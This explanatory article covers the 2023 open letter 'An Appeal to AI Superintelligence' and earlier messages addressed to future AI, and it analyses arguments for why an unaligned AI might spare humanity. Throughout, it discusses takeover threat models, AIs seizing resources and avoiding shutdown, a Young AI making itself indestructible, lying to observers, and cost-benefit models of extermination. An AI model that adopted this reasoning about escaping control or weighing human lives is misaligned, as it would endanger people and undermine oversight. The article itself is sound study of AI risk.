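# "An Appeal to AI Superintelligence": the 2023 letter asking future AI to spare humanity

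## The letter of March 2023 and the earlier messages to AI

*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023) is an open letter in which four authors ask a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, not to exterminate humanity. They posted it on 18 March 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated the dangers of advanced AI. The lead author, James D. Miller, is an economist at Smith College. Olle Häggström is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Alexander F. Miller was about to finish a computer science degree at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. James Miller, Häggström and Yampolskiy had previously worked together on a 2020 paper about when an AI might rewrite its own utility function, the rule an agent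 uses to score how desirable each outcome is.

"An Appeal to AI Superintelligence" is written as a letter. It opens with "Dear Computer Superintelligence", followed by "Please spare humanity" and an apology for any processing power that irrelevant arguments may waste. Fifteen short sections follow, under headings such as "This Might Be a Trap" and "Interacting with Aliens", with 31 footnotes and a bibliography. In the last section, the authors ask the AI to generate the most persuasive reasons it can for sparing people. Most of the arguments stand alone, so a reader who rejects one can still accept another. The authors made many separate arguments because they could not predict the AI's utility function, its decision theory, or which other powerful agents would be around when it decided.

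"An Appeal to AI Superintelligence" makes one assumption about its reader, that the AI neither loves nor hates people. The idea comes from a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who wrote of the AI that humans are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

### Why an AI might kill without malice

Two claims lie behind that sentence. The first, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence and goals vary independently, so a very capable agent could want almost anything, however pointless it looks to us. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The second claim is that AIs with very different goals would have instrumental reasons to seize matter and energy and to avoid being switched off, because doing so helps achieve nearly any goal.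 Miller has used the example of an AI whose only task is to keep a cup on a table for a week. If it cares about reducing its chance of failure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, it might rearrange the solar system to protect the cup, killing everyone without any hostility toward them.

Neither claim is settled. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that the orthogonality thesis is very informative about AI systems that learn from human writing, since they may pick up human values along with human language. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told Miller in April 2023 that AI assistants would not want to take over unless people built that drive into them. If either is right, the letter is less necessary. The letter is meant for the case where both are wrong and the result is an unaligned AI, one whose goals do not include human welfare.

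An AI like that would ignore a moral plea but still respond to instrumental reasons, because those are what made it dangerous. So the authors mostly avoid ethical arguments and look for ways living humans might help an AI get more paperclips.

### Promises and pleas before 2017

Rolf Nelson had tried something similar in 2007, on a mailing list called SL4. He imagined a rogue AI in 2040 that wants only to work out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do it. Nobody alive in 2007 could stop such a machine by force, so Nelson proposed to deter it with a public promise. If humanity ended up with a friendly AI instead, he would ask that AI, around 2050, to build a copy of the rogue with the same beliefs, goals and observations. The copy would run in a simulated world built to test how an AI treats people when it believes it has power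 over them. Nelson would let the copy finish its calculation if it spared humanity, and shut it down before it finished if it tried to destroy them. The real rogue AI would have read the whole internet, so it would know about the promise, but it could not tell whether it was the original or the copy.

Nelson gave a numerical version of the argument on his blog. In it, an AI that wipes people out gets a reward of 1 if its world is real and 0 if it is in the test, while an AI that takes control but leaves people reasonable freedom gets 0.999 either way. If the AI assigns probability *p* to being in the test, wiping people out has an expected reward of 1 − *p*, so sparing them is better when *p* exceeds 0.001. Much of the later writing in this line similarly argues that the AI gives up very little by sparing people, so a small doubt about whether its world is real is enough to make doing so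 worthwhile.

Nelson thought the plan was unlikely to succeed, but he considered the chance not negligible and described the plan as a possible "last line of defense". It could fail if the AI destroyed the world before thinking about simulations, or if its builders had programmed in the axiom that its world is real. He granted that neither he nor his readers would ever act on such an argument themselves, and asked only whether a machine might. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a post on the same blog, he pointed to a 2004 paper in which the philosopher Adam Elga had concluded that a rational villain facing a comparable threat should give in. Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion, and Nelson guessed that Elga would not give in either.

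J. Storrs Hall opened *Beyond AI* (2007), a popular book on the field, with a letter urging future AIs to keep the "clunky, preliminary, primitive consciences" that people had given them. Hall argued that a conscience solves a real problem, getting along with other agents, and that an AI should study the problem before discarding the solution. However, Hall was addressing AIs that already have a conscience, which a paperclip maximizer lacks.

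Miller returned to simulations in his book *Singularity Rising* (2012). The economist Robin Hanson observed in a review, *Miller's Singularity Rising*, that Miller was confident superintelligence would arrive by some path but never said which path was likely. As a long shot, Miller proposed putting a note in plain English into an advanced AI's code. The note instructs the AI to become friendly to humanity, then create a lesser AI, give it the same note, and leave it unsure whether its world is real. If the lesser AI obeys, its maker releases it into the real world; otherwise, its maker destroys it. An AI that reads the note has to wonder whether a greater AI is testing it in the same way. AIs do the testing in Miller's scheme, while Nelson's depends on humans one day obtaining a friendly AI and keeping a promise with its help.

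When Miller described the scheme on LessWrong, a commenter replied that a person persuading a superintelligence it is in a simulation would be like a horse persuading a person. The commenter added that anyone who could make an AI follow such a note would already have solved alignment. Miller answered that he meant the note literally, as a sentence for the AI to read and weigh, and that humans, unlike horses, can tell others about simulations. His answer addresses the complaint about communication but leaves open whether a much cleverer mind would believe what it read.

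### Turchin's "Message to Any Future AI"

The longest of these texts is the work of Alexey Turchin, a Russian transhumanist. Turchin (2017), in *Message to Any Future AI*, entered an early version for a prize on AI alignment, and by version 0.79, Turchin (2021) had some forty pages and around 40 separate arguments. He sorted them into five kinds of message:

- Explanations of why obeying people, accepting shutdown and improving itself slowly would serve the AI's own goal, whatever the goal is.
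- "Easter eggs", which make the AI doubt the nature of its reality. The main one is that it may be inside a testing simulation, perhaps with further simulations stacked above it.
- "Philosophical landmines", problems hard enough that they might halt an AI for good. Turchin advises the AI not to read that part until it has put the explanations and the Easter eggs into practice.
- A "great universal deal" among humans, AIs, aliens and the owners of any simulation. It rests on acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but who predict each other's choices.
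- The case that living people are worth more to the AI than their atoms, with an estimate of how little those atoms are worth.

Turchin addressed all this to what he calls a Young AI, one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He considers that stage the most dangerous, because the AI has rivals, humans may be trying to stop it, and it does not yet understand much. At that stage it might also still learn something new from a text. Turchin worried that it would otherwise find a literature full of stories in which an AI tricks its owners, escapes and takes over the world, and that it might read them as advice.

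Like Nelson, he made only modest claims for the method. His scheme puts better defences first: preventing or slowing the creation of dangerous AI, solving alignment, catching an AI as it turns on its makers, and keeping it confined. Messaging comes last, for an AI that people can no longer control. He estimated that publishing the text would raise humanity's chances of survival by roughly one per cent.

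A reader of the 2017 version raised an objection that applies to every text of this kind. Someone whose life is at stake will argue for being spared whether or not the arguments are true, so the AI should discount whatever it reads. Turchin replied that a strong motive can also help a person find strong arguments, and that some of his messages were commitments. If people bind themselves to having a friendly AI run tests on copies of rogue ones, a rogue AI could not learn this by reasoning alone. This is a good reply for commitments that people can be trusted to keep, but a weaker one for the rest of his list, most of which a capable AI could think of and check for itself.

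Other critics mainly questioned the assumptions about the AI that would read the message. Turchin tells any AI that knows it is benevolent to ignore the message. The physicist Stephen Holler objected in proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* that this assumes an AI can recognise its own benevolence. He also expected an AI to keep growing no matter what puzzles people set it, which would make the landmines useless.

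### What the 2023 letter took from Turchin

"An Appeal to AI Superintelligence" credits Nelson, Hall, Miller's book and Turchin in its opening footnote on the idea of writing to an AI. Four of the letter's footnotes give the authors' affiliations, and 12 of the other 27 cite Turchin. They credit him in connection with the value of keeping options open, the simulation, the watching aliens, a friendly AI in hiding, acausal trade, the offer to negotiate and the few resources needed to keep people alive. The letter's unusual request that an AI determined to kill everyone first make sure it can bring them back also comes from him.

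The letter's overlap with Turchin's work goes somewhat beyond the footnotes. Its section "This Might Be a Trap" warns that someone may have hidden code in the AI to punish an attack on humanity, and Turchin had written at length about secret circuit breakers that an AI could not safely search for. He had also suggested that an AI might be wrong about its own goals. The letter supports that idea with a newer concept, mesa-optimization, the possibility that training leaves an AI with a goal its designers never chose.

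Some of the material in "An Appeal to AI Superintelligence" is original. The section on markets argues that other AIs would see killing humans as a breach of property rights, which builds on Miller's economics and on a view of Hanson's that Miller had reported in 2012. The letter also adds an argument about the AI's relations with agents it may one day create. It leaves out most of Turchin's advice on obedience and slow self-improvement. The closest it comes to a landmine is a suggestion that the AI set its paperclip counter to infinity, declare victory and shut down.

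"An Appeal to AI Superintelligence" also asks for less than Turchin did, requesting survival in a state no worse than the present. Turchin wanted the AI to use a small share of its resources as a fully benevolent AI would, and even his minimum included an end to death and disease. An indifferent AI could grant the letter's request more easily, which perhaps makes it the better one. Turchin later endorsed the letter as a better-adapted statement of similar ideas. He had a formal reason to do so, since in his own text he had told AIs to accept only versions that he or an unnamed successor had authorised.

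### Why the authors wrote it

The main reason, given straight after the letter's opening plea, is that an AI will probably read the text before it has the power to destroy anyone. Although the letter is addressed to a superintelligence, its expected first reader is therefore a weaker AI, much like Turchin's Young AI. The authors say they argue at greater length than an AI would need because they wanted the text to appeal to people, and hoped some of them would improve the arguments. In the discussion below the letter, they invited readers to share copies to influence the training data from which future AIs learn. In one section they also admit to a more personal interest, which is that if an AI is going to kill them, they would like the chance to argue first, even to no effect.

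Häggström does not seem to have published a separate account of why he signed. That month he did explain why he signed a different letter, in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *The expert's alarm* (Kerpner, 2023) quotes him as saying, "The risk is that we create an artificial intelligence that destroys us." Someone with that fear can sensibly ask people to slow down and also appeal to a future AI in case they do not.

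The letter appeared on 18 March 2023, during a busy few weeks for AI. In February, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, had alarmed users by threatening some and declaring love to others. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. The call for a pause followed later in the month, and on 29 March Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he had not signed it because it asked for too little. In 2017, Turchin had extrapolated from trends and expected an AI that could understand simple language and the world around it between 2022 and 2024. Anyone who shared his view that messages should reach an AI while it is young had reason to think it was time to write them.

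Miller set out his wider view in an essay for a contest later in 2023. He recalled that in 2020 it had still seemed plausible that people would deploy powerful AI with extreme caution. By 2023 he expected companies to put such systems online as soon as they were commercially viable, because each would assume that its rivals would do so if it held back. He saw little prospect of stopping that race. He concluded that humanity's best chance was that even an unaligned superintelligence might find a practical benefit in preserving people and sharing a small part of the universe's resources with them. If it did, people might live far better than they do now, but they would lose most of what they could have had by developing AI slowly enough to keep it under their control. He put the odds of human survival by any route at between 10 and 40 per cent.

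## The letter's arguments from usefulness, cost and reputation

The letter starts with the argument that the AI may see no benefit in keeping people alive now but could discover one later, a modest version of Miller's hope.

### Keeping the option open

An AI that plans to turn planets into computing hardware must expect to learn far more than it knows now, and it might discover a use for people. If it has already killed everyone, it will have to go without them or spend resources bringing them back. Turchin stressed that an AI that spares people can still kill them later, while extermination is hard to undo.

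A small model shows when this reasoning works. Suppose that keeping people costs the AI *k*, that they prove useful with probability *r*, that their use is then worth *V*, and that recreating them after an extermination would cost *R*. An AI that has killed everyone and then finds a use for them can either pay *R* to recreate them or give up *V*. It will choose whichever is cheaper, so keeping people pays when

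*r* × (the smaller of *V* and *R*) > *k*.

Let *k* be 1. Suppose people have one chance in a thousand of proving useful, their use is worth a million, and recreating them costs 5,000. The expected loss from killing them is then 5, which is more than *k*, so the AI should keep them. The million doesn't affect this result, because an AI that can rebuild humanity for 5,000 never loses more than that. If the AI scans everyone first and the scans cut the cost of recreation to 500, the expected loss falls to 0.5. Killing people then becomes the better choice, as long as the scans cost little.

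Turchin's own figures suggest they would be. He thought that several milligrams of advanced computing material could hold the information about humanity, and that a small group of people could live on one space base weighing a few thousand tons or less. A surviving group would also lower *R*, because the AI could raise a larger population from it. The letter's request that a determined AI first make sure it can bring people back has the same effect, because an AI that complies can recreate people more easily and so has less reason to spare anyone.

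The argument also fails if *r* is negligible. Turchin suggested that people might help an AI simulate human history and so estimate what kinds of alien AI it may meet. They might also do simple work such as sorting garbage, although he conceded that nanotechnology could do that with fewer resources. He thought it safe to put humanity's usefulness at one per cent of the value of all the resources an AI could have, but he did not derive the figure. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree in *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

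One reader of the letter, answering in the role of the AI, wrote that it would probably keep people while it was unsure. But it would eventually work out the best strategy, he wrote, so its uncertainty would not protect anyone for long. That seems right, because option value is a good reason to delay but weakens as the AI learns.

### What people cost

"An Appeal to AI Superintelligence" says only that keeping people alive would probably take very little of the AI's resources. Turchin estimated the amount from the International Space Station, which weighs about 300 tons and supports six people, or 50 tons per person. He assumed that an AI could manage with 10 tons per person, so housing everyone would take roughly 100 billion tons. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much and makes up about half of the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system, so the habitat would use less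 than one part in 100 billion of that matter.

This figure is for a space habitat, and an AI would have to give up far more resources to leave the Earth intact. Turchin accepted that an AI would dismantle the planet if it were in a hurry to build a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's whole energy output, and that even a benevolent AI might be in such a hurry. He hoped that the Earth's strong gravity would make asteroids a better source of material. The letter asks for a life no worse than people have now, and it is not clear that a 10-ton share of a space station would provide that.

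Sparing people would also be a greater sacrifice for the AI early on. A Young AI confined to Earth has no asteroids to mine and cannot yet build anyone a habitat. Turchin admitted that human bodies are a convenient source of carbon for fuel and tiny machines, and people occupy land and use power that the AI could use. They can also switch it off, which he guessed would be a billion times worse for the AI than going without their atoms. So at this stage the main disadvantage of sparing people is the danger they pose. Turchin replied that an attempt at mass killing would increase the danger by provoking resistance, and that the AI would do better to make itself indestructible and meanwhile sell people things they want, such as treatments for ageing. This is sensible advice for an AI that might lose a fight, but it is less persuasive for one that could kill everyone at once.

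Even if sparing humanity would take only a negligible share of an AI's resources, that would not give the AI a reason to do it, Yudkowsky argued in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was answering people who expect superintelligences to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth blocks about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for us would lose that fraction of the sunlight. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wealth alone gives him no reason to send it to you.

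In the model, even a tiny cost *k* exceeds an expected benefit of zero, so a low cost alone is not a reason to spare humanity. The letter survives this objection because it also gives reasons to expect a benefit.

Readers on LessWrong objected to Yudkowsky's analogy in the discussion of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the forum's copy of the essay. Some pointed out that Arnault does give to charity, and that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has. One imagined a billionaire who seizes a company that made $77 a year and makes it enormously profitable. The company's founder then asks for a pension of $77 a year. A human billionaire might well agree, but probably out of sympathy, and the letter assumes the AI has none.

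### Bargaining with a growing power

People could instead offer the AI something in return for being spared. "An Appeal to AI Superintelligence" says that most people would happily go on producing training data if they could live at least as well as they did in 2023. It also offers to build machines that would search for other ways people could be valuable, and asks for a few centuries to try. Turchin promised to repay the AI for his atoms, in paperclips if it wanted them.

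By the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade, even when one is better at everything, if each concentrates on what it gives up least to produce. Yudkowsky accepts the law but denies that it protects anyone. The law shows only that trade can beat no trade if both parties continue to exist, and an AI could instead take the other party's land and sunlight. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the price of their hay. For trade to keep people safe, they would have to produce more from their share of sunlight than the AI could produce from it.

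Even a deal that benefits both sides may fail because neither can trust the other to keep it. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies a standard model from the study of war, in which two sides dispute resources worth 1. War destroys a share *d* of the resources, and the first side wins with probability *p*. Fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the first side and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the second. These add up to 1 − *d*, less than the full 1, so there is always some peaceful split that both prefer. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, fighting is worth 0.4 to each, so both are better off with any split that gives each more than 0.4.

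Peace is harder to keep when *p* is about to change. Suppose the two sides face ten such rounds, a war in the first settles all of them, and the AI's chance of winning will rise from 50 to 90 per cent after the first round. If humanity fights at once, it can expect 0.4 a round, or 4 in total. If it keeps the peace, the AI might let it have the whole first pot, worth 1, but humanity can then hope for at most 0.28 in each of the nine remaining rounds, because the AI could get 0.72 by fighting. That adds up to 3.52, so humanity does better to attack early. The AI can work this out too and strike first. Goldstein expects such shifts because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and may come to improve themselves. An agreement to limit self-improvement or accept an off-switch is especially hard to reach because it would itself change who is stronger.

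His model covers AIs whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. He notes that strategic models of conflict do not apply when one side is vastly stronger, as when people step on anthills. The letter's offer to negotiate therefore makes most sense early, while people still have something to bargain with, but the balance of power is also changing fastest then.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a way around the problem of trust, which is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that people and AIs could make a long series of small trades. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a podcast interview with Filan (2025), Salib explained that the two sides could not rely on a pact not to destroy each other, because no judges would be left to enforce it after a breach. If someone broke a contract to exchange some computing time for a cancer treatment,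 the courts would still be there to enforce it. Each trade also gives both sides a reason to want the next. Salib agreed that the argument fails for an AI so strong that it has nothing to fear from people, unless trade with them is worth enough to it. So the proposal might help with a Young AI, but human law would have to change first, and a letter to an AI cannot change it.

### A reputation among AIs

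If several powerful AIs exist, they might restrain one another. The letter argues that an AI which kills people and takes their possessions will look like a bad trading partner. Miller developed this argument in his 2023 contest essay, borrowing Hanson's observation that people do not murder rich pensioners for their money. Morality is part of the reason, but everyone who benefits from markets also benefits from secure property. An AI cannot predict which coalitions will form, so it cannot be sure it will never be the weak one. It would give up little by letting people keep what they need, and it would avoid setting a precedent that might later ruin it. Guive's *The case for AI property rights* similarly argues that everyone fears being next once seizure becomes normal.

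Miller's other argument was that market prices carry information about what goods are worth and what resources cost. He expected superintelligences to need that information more than we do, because their affairs would be more complicated. This is a reason for AIs to keep markets, but not necessarily to keep people in them. Miller acknowledged this, warning that a single AI might eliminate its rivals, or that AIs might run markets without humanity. He also worried that AIs able to read one another's inner workings could form binding alliances and exclude people, whom they could not trust. He concluded that if we cannot build AIs we understand, we might want AIs that cannot understand themselves either. A reader replied that building those would probably be beyond us too.

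Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the precedent would trouble other AIs. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they point out that nobody considers a man a thief for collecting eggs from his own hens. AIs could respect one another's property and ignore ours without inconsistency. The disagreement is about whether AIs would see people as weak owners, like Hanson's pensioners, or as something closer to livestock. Miller's argument gives AIs a reason to protect any owner whose position they might one day share, but a superintelligence has little reason to fear becoming as weak as a human, even if it may fear becoming weaker than its rivals.

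Turchin hoped that AIs with very different goals would adopt a shared rule of sparing their creators, because following it would show one another that they were worth having as partners. He thought that the rule would take up at most about one part in ten billion of a galactic AI's resources. A critic replied that kindness to those who can give nothing in return is poor evidence of how an AI will treat its equals, and that AIs would prefer whichever signal used the fewest resources, perhaps a formal proof of cooperation that takes a fraction of a joule. A signal of trustworthiness also works best when an untrustworthy agent would not bother to imitate it, and sparing people would take so little that any AI could do it. Sparing people would then prove little, although killing them when it was so easy not to might still be evidence of an AI's bad character.

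Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, makes a more careful economic case that does not depend on reputation. His AI cares nothing for people but wants the zinc they produce. It can take everything once, gaining *S*, and then get only *s* in each later period, because people flee to a rival AI. Or it can take a tolerable share, worth *T*, in every period. If δ is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one, moderation pays when

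δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* at 100, *T* at 40 and *s* at 10, δ must be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to meet this condition. The same condition applies to a single AI with no rivals, because people it has robbed will produce less. In his harshest case, where the AI has only one chance to take anything, people can refuse to produce more than they need to live on until the AI pays them in advance.

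Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. His conclusion also seems to depend on the AI never having the choice of replacing the zinc producers with machines. He relies on comparative advantage to explain why it would leave such work to people, so Yudkowsky's objection about horses applies here too. A patient AI would also be more willing to invest in replacements.

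### Aliens, a hidden AI and the AI's own creations

The letter also suggests that the AI may have to deal with aliens, who might have evolved biologically and might trust an AI more if it had treated its biological creators well. People could serve as ambassadors. Killing everyone and recreating them later might not fool aliens who had picked up Earth's broadcasts or were already watching. Aliens already watching evidently tolerate biological life, but they might not tolerate an AI that converts everything into paperclips. In his contest essay, Miller estimated a 10 per cent chance that aliens are nearby, a 50 per cent chance that they would then stop a murderous AI, and a 50 per cent chance that they would do so without wiping us out. Together, these estimates give humanity a 2.5 per cent chance of being rescued by aliens.

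Turchin told proto.life that the aliens' own AIs would judge an AI's trustworthiness by how it had behaved in earlier dealings. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay used the same argument against the Arnault analogy, saying that a billionaire who betrays people who helped him will find other billionaires more cautious. An AI might need millions of years to be sure that it has no peers, and the atoms it could gain from humans would matter less and less as it spread through space.

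Turchin's critic replied that an AI could justify preserving anything on the grounds that aliens might want it. The argument needs some reason to think that friendly aliens are more likely than cruel or indifferent ones. An AI that met a civilisation of octopus-like creatures could also lie, inventing tentacled creators and manufacturing a few as evidence. Turchin answered that the aliens' AI might detect the lie, and that no later AI can catch the radio signals already travelling away from Earth at the speed of light. This is a good answer to the worry about lying, but it doesn't establish what aliens would want. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, a later proposal, also tries to influence what they want, with a message asking them to favour any AI that has treated its creators well.

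The letter also lists people in other Everett branches, the parallel histories of many-worlds quantum mechanics, as possible observers. It suggests too that another group of humans may have built an AI that shares human values and is now hiding. Such an AI would care about people for their own sake, so the complaint about hens and eggs does not apply to it. But if it were strong enough to punish the killing of humanity, it could probably have prevented the killing, and if it is weak, the unaligned AI has less to fear. The threat is most credible if the hidden AI expects to grow stronger later.

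The last of these arguments concerns agents that the AI will create. Even a superintelligence cannot send instructions faster than light, so its distant agents may drift away from its goals and become dangerous. The letter expresses hope for an equilibrium in which created agents do not destroy their creators, and suggests that the AI could help establish it by sparing humanity. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2017), models a different response to the same problem. In this model, an AI that wants paperclips may hold back from developing more powerful AIs because it could lose control of them, just as humans could lose control of it. Sparing people would protect the AI less directly than this restraint, because it would work only if the AI's agents treated it as a precedent. An agent strong enough to overthrow its maker might not care how its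 maker had treated humans.

### What kind of survival

Alex Beyman, who wrote a counter-letter on LessWrong, granted that some of these arguments are valid but objected that they justify keeping far fewer people alive than the letter proposes. He wrote that conserving three-toed sloths takes a few thousand animals, not a billion. Similarly, an AI that wanted to keep its options open could hold a small, genetically viable human population in a space habitat. He added that the letter gives no calculation to show that keeping nearly eight billion people alive takes fewer resources than recreating them.

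This objection to the argument from option value is hard to answer. The first few thousand people preserve most of what the AI might later need, and each further billion uses more resources for very little benefit. Turchin's figures show that the amount would be tiny, but Yudkowsky's point about Arnault applies again. The reputation arguments are stronger here. If other AIs respect human property, or judge an AI by how it treats its creators, then killing all but a few thousand people would damage its reputation almost as much as killing everyone.

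Another reader worried about how the survivors would live. The letter's arguments rely heavily on small chances of large gains or losses, and this commenter feared that they might reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of suffering on a vast scale. None of the arguments clearly encourages an AI to give people lives worth living. Thompson accepts that the patient AI in his model might keep people as slaves, and he expects it to provide food, healthcare and education as far as these raised output. An AI that kept people only as a record, or for possible trade with aliens, would not even have that incentive. Most of the letter's arguments give an AI a reason to keep people alive, but it would have a reason to treat them well only if someone with power over it cared how they lived.

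## The letter's arguments from an AI's uncertainty

If the AI's world is a computer simulation, whoever runs it could watch how the AI treats people, then reward it or shut it down. "An Appeal to AI Superintelligence" argues that the AI cannot rule this out and should act accordingly, but does not claim to know that the AI is in a simulation.

### Why an AI might doubt that its world is real

The general argument comes from a 2003 paper by Bostrom. Suppose advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their past. The simulated minds in a given period would then greatly outnumber the original ones, and a mind that could not tell which kind it was should conclude that it is probably simulated.

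The letter applies this to the years in which people first build a superintelligence. If they succeed in giving it human values, their descendants will probably see those years as among the most important in history. They might run a huge number of simulations to learn how likely success had been. They might also run them for fun, as people now play the Hearts of Iron strategy games about the Second World War. Turchin added that simulators could save effort by modelling one main character in detail and treating everyone else as background. An AI on the verge of taking over would be an obvious main character, so he thought the simulators would probably be interested in its conduct. He put an AI's chance of being in a simulation above one half, and perhaps above 99 per cent.

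According to the letter, even a tiny chance of such a future should make the AI think that it is probably in a simulation. Whether this follows depends on whether the AI should weight each possible future by the number of AIs like itself in it. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that people align their AI and later simulate a million unaligned ones. With the weighting, the AI compares a thousand expected copies with one original, and is 99.9 per cent sure that it is a copy. Without it, the AI's chance of being a copy is only one in a thousand, because all the copies belong to a future that will probably never happen. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, but even the lower figure might be enough for the letter's purposes.

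The simulators must also care what happens to the people in the simulation. The letter suggests that they might be testing whether the AI is trustworthy, as in Nelson's 2007 proposal. They might instead be studying human civilisation, in which case killing everyone could end the simulation, and the AI with it. The letter also promises that if its authors ever have influence over a simulation containing a superintelligence that treats humanity with respect, they will treat that AI kindly. It acknowledges that they cannot guarantee the rest of civilisation will do the same.

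Two further arguments in this part of the letter are weaker. The letter argues that an AI able and willing to destroy humanity would prove Bostrom right about the dangers of AI, and so should take his views on simulations more seriously. But being right about one subject is only slight evidence of being right about the other. The letter also mentions a thought experiment called Roko's basilisk. In the letter's version, an aligned AI simulates our era to punish copies of people who knowingly helped to build an unaligned one. Those simulations would test people, so whoever ran them would not need to care how the unaligned AI behaved.

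### How small a doubt is enough

Let *p* be the AI's probability that it is in a testing simulation, *L* what it loses by failing the test, and *c* what it costs to spare people if the world is real. Killing everyone has an expected cost of *pL*, and sparing them has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*. Sparing people therefore pays when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

Turchin thought that an AI could imitate a benevolent one using a millionth of its resources. If the AI controlled the galaxy, that share would still give humanity about 100,000 stars. If *L* is everything the AI has and *c* is a millionth of that, sparing people is the better choice once *p* exceeds about one in a million. If *p* is one in a thousand, the AI's expected loss from killing people is a thousand times its loss from sparing them.

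However, *L* may be much smaller than it looks. A simulator who switches off a paperclip maximizer takes away only simulated paperclips. If the AI wants real ones, it has lost nothing, unless the simulator would have given it something outside the simulation. Nelson's example avoids this problem because his rogue AI wants to finish a calculation, and a calculation inside a simulation is still a calculation. The letter's promise of kind treatment might also help, but it does not specify what the AI would receive.

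The warning about hidden code in "This Might Be a Trap" doesn't have this weakness. The letter says its authors have planted no such code but that others might have. Stories and scholarship about dangerous AI are so common that the AI's makers have probably come across some, and a few may have been clever enough to prepare. The letter compares such a trap to an army pretending to retreat in confusion so that its enemy will attack recklessly. It asks the AI to imagine that one of its makers is as talented as John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who also foresaw a technological singularity. Turchin's secret circuit breakers included an alarm that would respond to an AI's first thought of treachery.

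A working trap would stop the AI from making real paperclips, so here *L* could be everything. But *p* falls as the AI learns to inspect its own code and replace its hardware, so the warning is most persuasive to a Young AI and much less so to a superintelligence that has rebuilt itself from scratch.

### Pascal's mugging and the opposite simulator

An argument that relies on one chance in a million resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss leads an agent to hand over whatever a stranger demands. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give the example of someone who tells a paperclip maximizer that they control an infinite universe and will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it gives them a few resources. A one-in-a-trillion probability that the threat is real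 might be enough to make it comply. Three of the four people who wrote the letter had therefore already suggested that an AI might make itself immune to this kind of argument by changing its utility function so that it no longer gains by giving in.

Turchin replied that the chance of being in a simulation is not tiny, which is a fair answer if his estimate is anywhere near right. But Pascal's original wager, about belief in God, faces another objection that applies here too, and Beyman did complain that the letter's threats resemble religion. Just as there could be a god who punishes believers, there could be a simulator who punishes an AI for sparing people. Let *q* be the probability of such a simulator, and suppose that the AI would again lose *L*. Sparing people now pays only when

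(*p* − *q*)*L* > (1 − *p* − *q*)*c*.

If *q* equals *p*, the left side is zero and the argument fails however large *L* is, because the two simulators cancel out and the AI still loses something by sparing people in the real world. If *p* is 1 per cent and *q* is 0.9 per cent, sparing people is still clearly better, since with *L* and *c* as before, *p* only has to exceed *q* by about one in a million. So the argument works only if there is some reason to think that simulators who reward mercy are more likely than simulators who punish it, but a weak reason may be enough.

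Turchin offered one such reason, which is that the AI can easily reverse a decision to spare people but not a decision to kill them. The same reason supports keeping options open. He added that Pascal asks people to act, whereas the AI only has to refrain from acting, and that dozens of weak reasons for sparing people add up.

This supports waiting if the AI expects to learn more about who runs its world, but it doesn't show that *p* is greater than *q*. A simulator who disliked mercy might shut the AI down while it waited, and that would be irreversible too. Having many weak reasons to spare people doesn't help either if there are as many equally good reasons to kill them.

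Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, gives a better reason. The obvious candidates to simulate Earth just before superintelligence are Earth's descendants, either a civilisation that shares human values or an unaligned AI that replaced such a civilisation. He thinks the civilisation has at least as much reason to run these simulations as the AI does, and probably more. An unaligned AI that studied its own past would not necessarily punish mercy either. The trap argument is even less vulnerable to this objection, because a human programmer has an obvious reason to punish an AI for attacking people and almost no reason to punish it for sparing them.

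### Trade with people in other branches

If Everett branches exist, people may have aligned their AI in some of them and failed in others. The letter suggests that an unaligned AI in one branch could engage in acausal trade with people in another. The people who succeeded would create many AIs like the unaligned one and find out what each wanted and whether it would let humanity flourish if it had the choice. If it would, they would do some of what it wanted in their own branch, such as making paperclips. The unaligned AI could predict this without receiving any signal, so it could spare the people around it and expect people in other branches to make paperclips in return. The trade would work only if the AI cared about paperclips in branches it can never see.

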